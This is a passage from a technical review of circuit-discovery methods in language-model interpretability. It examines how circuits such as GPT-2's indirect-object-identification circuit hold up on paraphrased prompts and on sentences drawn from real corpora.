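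Rai and colleagues therefore treat each cluster as a hypothesis, though other evidence supports one split that matters for IOI. In GPT-2 small, most ABBA prompts ended up in one cluster and most BABA prompts in another, and Franco and colleagues had found the same split with a different method. In Llama and Qwen, the two orders shared a cluster. For paraphrases, clustering is probably most useful as a low-compute way to decide which wordings to run transfer tests on.

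### Looking for what paraphrases share

Zhang and colleagues, whose Claude-written templates and rewrite rules came up earlier, use paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. They reason that if several sentences pose the same problem in different words, whatever the model does on all of them must belong to the task, and the rest is noise from the wording. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, looks for the common part in the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. These gradients show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

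The method takes 100 prompts with five rewrites each. For prompt $i$, it averages the gradient over the $M$ rewrites $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{iM}$:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta L(x_{ij})$$

If the effects of wording are random, they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The method next divides each layer's weights into two blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP, which makes 24 blocks in GPT-2 small. Within each block, it applies singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients to find a small set of perpendicular directions that covers 95% of the gradients' squared length.

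Finally, it scores each unit $u$, meaning an attention head or one of the two weight matrices in an MLP:

$$I(u) = c_b \cdot \frac{\lVert U_u \rVert^2}{d_u}$$

Here $c_b$ measures how consistent the gradients in block $b$ are. It is 1 if they point the same way for every prompt and close to 0 if they cancel out. $U_u$ is the part of the block's main directions that falls on the weights of unit $u$, and $d_u$ is the number of those weights. A unit gets a high score if its block responds consistently across prompts and the unit accounts for a large share of the response. The scores rank heads and MLP matrices but give no information about the edges between them.

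On IOI in GPT-2 small, the spectral method's ten highest-ranked heads were all among the 26 in the circuit from Wang and colleagues, and EAP-IG did equally well. Further down the list, the spectral method did worse than the EAP methods, with an average precision of 0.69 compared with their 0.86 to 0.89. Ranking all 26 heads first would give an average precision of 1, and a random order would give about 0.18. The spectral method ranked the name movers and S-inhibition heads slightly higher than EAP-IG did, but it often missed the induction and duplicate token heads, which detect the repeated name.

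Zhang and colleagues also replaced the activations of the top-ranked heads with corrupted ones and measured how quickly the model's preference for the right answer disappeared. By this test, their ranking was about as good as those from the EAP methods on nine of 12 tasks in GPT-2 small. On the other three, removing four-fifths of the effect took roughly 20 to 40 heads, compared with 5 to 15 for the better EAP variants. In Pythia-160M, the ranking was about as good on six tasks. These are good results for a method that ranks heads without using corrupted prompts, but IOI researchers who already have such prompts would do better with EAP-IG.

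Going from two rewrites to 15 didn't improve average precision on IOI, and the share of the top ten heads that belonged to the known circuit fell slightly, from 97% to 87%. If averaging over rewrites removes random noise, the increase should have cut that noise by a factor of about 2.7. Perhaps the rewrites are too alike for their noise to average out, or perhaps wording noise was never much of a problem with 100 prompts. A run with one wording per prompt would help to decide between these explanations, but the experiment started at two, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing helps the ranking at all.

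### Is the shared part the task?

The assumption that paraphrases share only the task is doubtful. The rewrites of an IOI prompt all keep its names and end in "to", and the model also does whatever it does with any English sentence. Zhang and colleagues found nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 small that ranked highly on most of their 12 tasks, from IOI to subject–verb agreement. A model may well need those heads for IOI, but they aren't specific to it.

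The mixture experiment suggests a more serious problem. Suppose the model uses one mechanism on half the rewrites of each prompt, with gradient $a$, and another mechanism on the other half, with gradient $b$. Let both gradients have length 1 and be perpendicular, so that they have nothing in common. The average for every prompt is then

$$\bar g_i = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

This is the same for all 100 prompts, so the consistency $c_b$ is exactly 1. The decomposition finds a single direction, a blend of $a$ and $b$, that accounts for everything. The response would therefore appear perfectly consistent even though the model handles the two kinds of rewrite in completely different ways. The units from both mechanisms would appear in one ranking, just as the edges for addition and entity binding ended up in one circuit.

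The example is extreme, but its set-up is close to the real one, since similar operations (clefts, possessives, split sentences) recur across the IOI rewrites. The method averages the rewrites of each prompt before the decomposition, so the decomposition can't undo the blending. A simple change would be to decompose the gradients of all 500 rewrites without averaging them first. In the example, this would give two equally strong directions, and the consistency would fall to 0.71. The researcher could then check whether the rewrites on each direction share a feature, such as a cleft.

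### Keeping the best of several circuits

Wu and Barez build one circuit from a question and one from each of its nine paraphrases, then keep whichever of the ten is most faithful on the original question.

They also tried averaging the edge scores over the question and its paraphrases, but this worked no better than using the question alone. They suggest that averaging favours edges that score well on all the wordings and leaves out those that matter only for the original question. In the invented table, for example, edge C is the most important edge for wording 1 but ranks only third in the average.

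Wu and Barez measured how much the circuits overlap to check whether the one selected from ten was just a random set of edges that happened to give the right answer. For one IOI prompt, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges each. One came from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts, one from the prompt itself and five from other prompts in the same dataset. All seven circuits shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one from the prompt itself, so a search on that prompt alone would have missed them.

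The 66 shared edges are not a coincidence, since seven random sets of 500 edges would almost certainly have none in common. Wu and Barez see them as preliminary support for a shared mechanism underlying the different circuits. But they make up only 13% of each circuit, and the comparison doesn't test what they can do on their own. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the edges common to all conditions performed badly by themselves in the largest model. Running the 66 edges alone on a range of IOI prompts would be an easy next step. The comparison also used ordinary dataset prompts rather than paraphrases, so the overlap is little evidence of whether these edges would survive a deliberate rewording.

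### Why the best score rises with the number of tries

Wu and Barez report that faithfulness rises steadily as they add paraphrases. It cannot fall, because they take the best score so far, and the best of eleven scores is always at least as high as the best of the first ten.

The effect can be large even if paraphrasing contributes nothing. Suppose each circuit, whatever its source, has an independent 20% chance of scoring above 0.8. The chance that the best of $N$ circuits does so is

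$$1 - 0.8^N$$

This is 20% for one circuit, 67% for five and 89% for ten. So a rising curve isn't evidence that paraphrases find better circuits. A fair test compares the best circuit found with paraphrases to the best of equally many circuits from another source.

Besides the fully random circuits, which did badly, Wu and Barez compared paraphrasing with adding random noise to the original question's edge scores and with swapping 10% or 30% of the circuit's edges for random ones. On astronomy questions, both methods found some small, faithful circuits, but paraphrasing did better with the same number of tries. Some of the benefit of paraphrasing therefore comes from trying several variations on a reasonable circuit, and paraphrases seem to provide better variations than random changes do.

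A test on gender bias in GPT-2 small gives some independent support, because it doesn't rely on the score used to select the circuits. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts, such as "The doctor said that", on which the model strongly favoured the stereotypical pronoun. They looked for gender-related features in the best and worst of the ten circuits using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into more interpretable parts. Switching off the gender-related features from the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The best circuits do seem to contain more of what drives the answer. But comparing the best with the worst is a generous test, and the researchers kept only prompts whose best circuit had already scored above 0.8.

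Testing on held-out wordings would be a more direct check. After choosing a circuit on the original question, the researcher would write, say, five new paraphrases that weren't used to build or choose it, and run all ten circuits on them. If the winner is still clearly ahead of the other nine, its lead wasn't luck. If its score drops to about their average, most of the lead came from the selection.

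A drop could also mean that the model switches to a different mechanism on the new wording, and the winning circuit might still be correct for the original question. For IOI, the researcher can tell the two explanations apart by first changing only the names. A circuit that won by luck should lose its lead when the names change, while one that depends on the wording should keep it until the rest of the sentence changes.

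## Prompts taken from real text

Paraphrased templates contain only the wordings that a person or a language model produced on request. Text that people wrote for other reasons is more varied and closer to a model's training data, but the researcher has to find passages that pose the task, decide what counts as the right answer and build a corrupted partner for each passage.

### Getting prompts from a corpus

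The most direct method is to search a corpus for sentences that already fit the task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) searched WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for natural examples of subject–verb agreement and cut each sentence off before the verb, as in "The origins of Imagism". They collected 80 such prompts, half with plural subjects, and wrote the corrupted version of each by hand ("The origin of Imagism").

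If the task has a simple definition, a program can do the whole search. Induction heads, for example, copy from earlier text by predicting B after A if B followed A before. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tests them on natural text using positions in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, where the next token has already appeared in the passage. This filter can supply thousands of prompts, but some don't test copying, because a word like "the" has nearly always appeared earlier and a model can predict it without copying. Also requiring the same token to come before it both times would give a purer set.

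Researchers can also place a test item in a real passage. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate one attribute of an entity from its others, puts its entities in contexts from Wikipedia. The researcher still chooses the entity and knows its attributes, but a passage written about Paris may contain details that make no sense for Lima.

Researchers can also start from the model's behaviour. They collect passages where the model predicts the next token well, or where one component has a large effect. They don't need to choose a task in advance, but they then have to work out what task the passages have in common.

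### Why IOI is hard to find

A search for natural IOI prompts would look for two names, a second mention of one of them, and a phrase such as "gave a drink to" followed by the other. People rarely write like this, because after introducing Mary and John, most would continue with "he gave her a drink", which leaves no name to predict. Writers have the most reason to repeat names when a pronoun would be ambiguous, so the search would probably return a disproportionate number of passages about two men or two women.

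Real passages also tend to mention everyone several times. If Mary has already appeared three times when John hands her the drink, both names are repeated, and the three-step algorithm gives no answer, just as on the DoubleIO prompts. If there are five people in the room, the researcher has to choose which wrong name to use in the logit difference. The word that comes next in the text is only one of several reasonable choices, which also include "his", "the" and "everyone". Many characters also have names that are several tokens long.

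The model may have memorised the passage, especially if it comes from a famous novel. One check is to replace the names throughout with similarly common ones. If the model's preference for the right name mostly disappears, it was probably recalling the text.

The corrupted partner is even harder to create. Rai and colleagues explain that EAP-IG and similar methods need a partner with the same number of tokens as the original prompt, so that activations from the two prompts line up. Swapping the second "John" for "Bob" keeps the length but introduces someone the passage has never mentioned. If the text calls him "her brother John", the swap also implies that Mary has a brother named Bob.

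The choice of corrupted prompt affects which computation the circuit captures. On multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez remove the question from the corrupted prompt, which brings out the edges that connect the question with the options. They note that the MIB benchmark instead changes the option labels, for instance from letters to numbers, and argue that the resulting circuits mostly match labels. Researchers can't tell from a real passage itself which of these comparisons is right.

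*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied IOI in six models using 165 sentence frames that it describes as natural, 11 times as many as the original set. But these frames are still templates rather than corpus text. Each holds two single-token names, and the prompts in a pair differ only in which name is repeated. Nobody seems to have tested the IOI circuit on sentences from a corpus.

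### Lining up prompts of different lengths

Varying length is the only obstacle with a worked-out technical solution. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) start from a weakness of EAP, which gives each edge a single score summed over all token positions. Positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel, and an edge with small effects at every position can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, preventing cancellation replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while applying the same scoring method to different subsets of the data replaced only 3.9%.

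Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores every edge separately at each position, including the attention edges that carry information between positions. This gives GPT-2 small about 593,000 edges on an average ABBA prompt. But averaging the scores over prompts makes sense only if the token at a given position plays the same role in every prompt.

A schema solves this by dividing every prompt into the same ordered list of spans, each with a role. These are the nine spans of the human-written schema for ABBA prompts, with an invented longer sentence for comparison:

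| Role | Usual prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | When | After the long meeting, |
| Correct name | Mary | Mary |
| Conjunction | and | and |
| Repeated name, first mention | John | John |
| Word after it | went | walked |
| First action | to the store, | back to the old hotel, and |
| Repeated name, second mention | John | John |
| Second action | gave a drink | gave a drink |
| Final word | to | to |

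The method scores the edges between individual tokens in each prompt, adds up the scores of those that connect the same components in the same two spans, and averages the totals over prompts. If $D$ is the set of prompts, $g_x$ gives the token-level scores in prompt $x$, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges that the span-level edge $e$ stands for, the score of $e$ is

$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

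The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges that connect to each other. To test it on a new prompt, the researchers replace each span-level edge with all the token-level edges it stands for.

Long spans would bring back some of the original problem. In a novel, 40 tokens might separate the two mentions of John. The scores inside that span are still summed, so they can still cancel, and a longer span has more edges contributing to its total. A single edge from the span to the final word would also become 40 edges in the test. Splitting the span would help only if it could be split into the same parts in every passage.

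The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues needed separate schemas for ABBA and BABA prompts, because a shared schema would have had to put both names into one span, mixing their signals. Real sentences can put the place, the people and the object in many orders, and each order would need its own schema and its own circuit.

### Schemas written by people and by Claude

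Writing a schema takes some knowledge of the task, and applying it to hundreds of prompts is tedious. Haklay and colleagues gave both jobs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude drafted three schemas, each from five prompts, and merged them into one. In a second version, the researchers also gave Claude a mask marking the tokens with above-average influence on the studied model's answer, as estimated from gradients.

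The labelling was checked for validity and correctness. It is valid if every token belongs to exactly one span and the spans are in order. Correctness is the share of spans that a person using the same schema labelled the same way.

| Model and task | Valid, no mask | Correct, no mask | Valid, mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI (ABBA) | 92.4% | 88.3% | 98.7% | 86.8% |
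| GPT-2 small, IOI (BABA) | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI (ABBA) | 99.9% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI (BABA) | 95.1% | 81.5% | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, pronouns, set 1 | 98.5% | 89.0% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, pronouns, set 2 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |

In the pronoun task, the model has to pick which of two people "she" refers to. The validity figures are the best of three runs, and the runs varied a lot. For the first row without the mask, the three runs gave 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8%. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't reach the required validity.

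The mask led to better spans, though it did not consistently improve the labelling. On greater-than, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span when it worked without the mask. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema does. Circuits from the masked schemas reproduced the model's top prediction about as well as circuits of the same size from human-written schemas, and slightly better for IOI in Llama. Circuits that ignored position had to be much larger to do as well.

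All these prompts came from templates, though, with 15 for IOI, one for greater-than and 33 pairs for pronouns. Even on such regular sentences, Claude and the human annotator disagreed about roughly one span in ten on IOI in GPT-2 small. Newer models would presumably do better, but real passages would be harder to label. The researchers also discarded prompts with invalid labels, up to 10% of the data. On real text, that rule would tend to remove the passages least like a template, which a wider test set is meant to add.

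### An agreement circuit on Wikipedia sentences

Yao and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between templates and corpus text. Using templates such as "The guard near the doctors", they found a circuit in Pythia-1B with only one attention head and 18 neurons (single units inside the MLPs). Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, the head carries that information to the last word, and eight neurons there raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

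They measured necessity, the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they mean-ablate the circuit. They also measured sufficiency. For this, they insert the circuit's activations from the partner prompt, in which the subject has the opposite number, and see how far the preference moves towards the partner's. If $G_b$ is the preference on the original prompt, $G_s$ on the partner and $G_{C \leftarrow s}$ after the swap, then

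$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

On the original template, the swap moves the preference from 3.48 to −2.30. A complete reversal would move it to −3.48, so sufficiency is 5.78/6.96, or 83%.

| Prompts | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
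| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText sentences | 73% | 82% |
| "The guard near the doctors often" | not reported | 42% |

The circuit does almost as well on Wikipedia sentences as on its own template. This extends the result to new kinds of subjects, because all 16 in the template are words for people, such as "guard" and "customer", while those in WikiText include symptoms, budgets and the walls of a nave. But neither measure switches off the rest of the model, so the result doesn't show that the circuit could produce the right verb by itself.

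Adding one adverb does far more damage than switching to Wikipedia text. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only when the verb comes straight after a noun phrase. Their WikiText set could not test this because none of its 80 prompts has a word like "often" before the verb. All 80 begin with "The" and the subject, and in 62 the next word is "of". Searching real text for sentences that fit a task tends to return sentences that look like the template.

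The handmade partners are also a little odd. "The affairs of the CWGC" becomes "The affair of the CWGC", which means something else, and a song described as "a cheery little tune" becomes several songs with the same description. The model's average preference for the right verb is 4.29 on the original sentences (odds of about 73 to 1) and 3.75 on the partners (about 43 to 1). The difference could come from the partners' awkward wording, or from Pythia having memorized the originals, since its training data includes Wikipedia.

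### A head that made more sense on web text

The IOI circuit contains two negative name movers, heads that lower the score of the correct name, which looks like a mistake on IOI prompts alone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, on OpenWebText and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

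In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head suppresses "Mary". Copying is correct in this case, but across web text the suppression improves the model's predictions on average. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative heads hedge against serious mistakes, and the web text results support a similar explanation.

The researchers first looked at a sample from the 5% of completions where the head had the largest effect, and 80% fitted this description. That sample favours dramatic cases, so they also ran a test across the whole corpus. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the word it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence from the normal model after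 this partial deletion, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the divergence after ablating the head's direct effect entirely, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

The share was 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head mattered most. This figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, although most of its effect on the model's accuracy is direct. McDougall and colleagues also say they can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a word, or by how much.

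Returning to IOI, they found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation when the name movers are missing, because these heads then have nothing to suppress and stop lowering Mary's score. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a later study of this kind of self-repair, includes the same head, but its GPT-2 experiment uses pairs of IOI prompts, so it doesn't extend the evidence from web text.

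### Tracing without a matched pair

Some methods avoid the search for a corrupted partner altogether. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start at the predicted token and work backwards, keeping each edge whose contribution is above a threshold. Every vector $y$ in the residual stream is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and the contribution of $z_j$ is its share of the total proximity, where

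$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\bigl(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\bigr)$$

If two components contribute 7 and 3 to a total of 10, their shares are 0.7 and 0.3. If they contribute 8 and −2 to a total of 6, their shares are 1 and 0, so a component that works against the result may get no credit. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods can miss negative heads for this kind of reason.

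The method needs one run of the model and works on any text. For 50 IOI prompts, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. It found the known IOI heads, along with several others that were active on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared only when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. A trace of a single real passage would therefore include components the model uses for any English sentence, and removing them requires a comparison prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method to compare languages, also notes that the method tends to find larger circuits with more generic parts.

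The choice of comparison prompt can change the result. On the greater-than task, the corrupted year usually ends in 01, and the "greater-than" heads mattered about as much for that year as for the others. This makes sense because the model still has to rule out 00. The same heads mattered less for a comparison year ending in 00.

On 1,000 sentences of web text, which components were important in Llama 2 7B depended on the part of speech of the current word, especially for function words such as prepositions. This result describes how the model processes text in general and doesn't test any particular circuit. Since nothing was ablated, a component with a large contribution might still be dispensable.

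*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) automated more of the choice of task by grouping passages from a corpus automatically, and it built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features for thousands of these groups. Most such groups have no clear wrong answer, so a circuit has to account for something like the probability of the actual next word instead of a logit difference.

A successor, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), built feature circuits in GPT-2 small from CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications. One circuit traces the idea of "-self", as in "herself", from layer 8 to layer 12. The paper also reports that some links are spurious correlations. These are likely in uncontrolled text, where two features can be active together simply because people often use the same words together. Matched pairs of prompts that change one of those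 words and keep the other would expose many of these links.

### The choice of corpus

Real text from a single source can be as misleading as a template. The classic example is neuron 221 in BERT, described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The Quora questions that activated it most strongly were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

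Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the same space, and only 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. A convincing pattern in one corpus therefore did not show that the neuron was special. The researchers attribute this partly to the corpora, each of which occupies its own region of BERT's internal space.

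*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responded by checking that the passages behind each of its interpretations came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. This is a weak test, and the paper accepts that the illusion could still occur. The agreement result has the same weakness because WikiText contains only encyclopaedia prose. Fiction would be a useful second corpus for agreement and probably the best first one for IOI, since novels often describe people giving things to each other.

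### Working out why a circuit fails

Success on real text shows that the mechanism works outside the templates, but a failure is harder to interpret because it could have many causes. The passage may differ from the template in its names, length, topic and number of repeated words, and its corrupted partner may be a poor match. A new wording can also change which circuit the model uses, as Wu and colleagues found.

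Meaning is another possible cause. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit that uses examples in the prompt to label new items. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, the circuit accounted for most of the model's performance. When the labels were meaningful words, the model also used their meaning, through components outside the circuit. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 3.8 nats (natural-log units) with meaningful labels and by 1.1 with symbols. In Qwen, an enlarged circuit of 189 heads came within 0.16 nats of the full model's 2.87 on meaningful labels, so researchers could find the missing parts once they knew to look. IOI could easily have the same problem. If a passage says that Mary is thirsty, the model may predict "Mary" without relying on the repetition of "John", and a correct IOI circuit would look incomplete.

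A researcher could narrow down the cause by turning a real passage into a template in stages:

1. Keep the original passage.
2. Replace the names with common single-token ones.
3. Remove everything before the sentences that pose the task.
4. Reduce what remains to a plain template.

The full model and the circuit both need a score at each stage. If the circuit recovers after the names change, the cause was probably rare names, awkward tokenisation or memory. If it recovers only after the earlier text is removed, the cause is more likely to be meaning or extra repetitions. Random components from the same layers should go through the same stages, because ablating almost any component lowers performance somewhat. In one of Xu's tests on synthetic sequences, removing six selected heads cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, but removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it, to 10.6%.

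No published study seems to compare one circuit on templates, paraphrases and matched real text. Yao and colleagues come closest, but they inserted words into their templates instead of paraphrasing them, and their WikiText sentences have no template counterparts. The scores of 83% and 82% could therefore be similar because two effects cancel out, with the new vocabulary making the task harder for the circuit and the simple "The origins of" structure making it easier.
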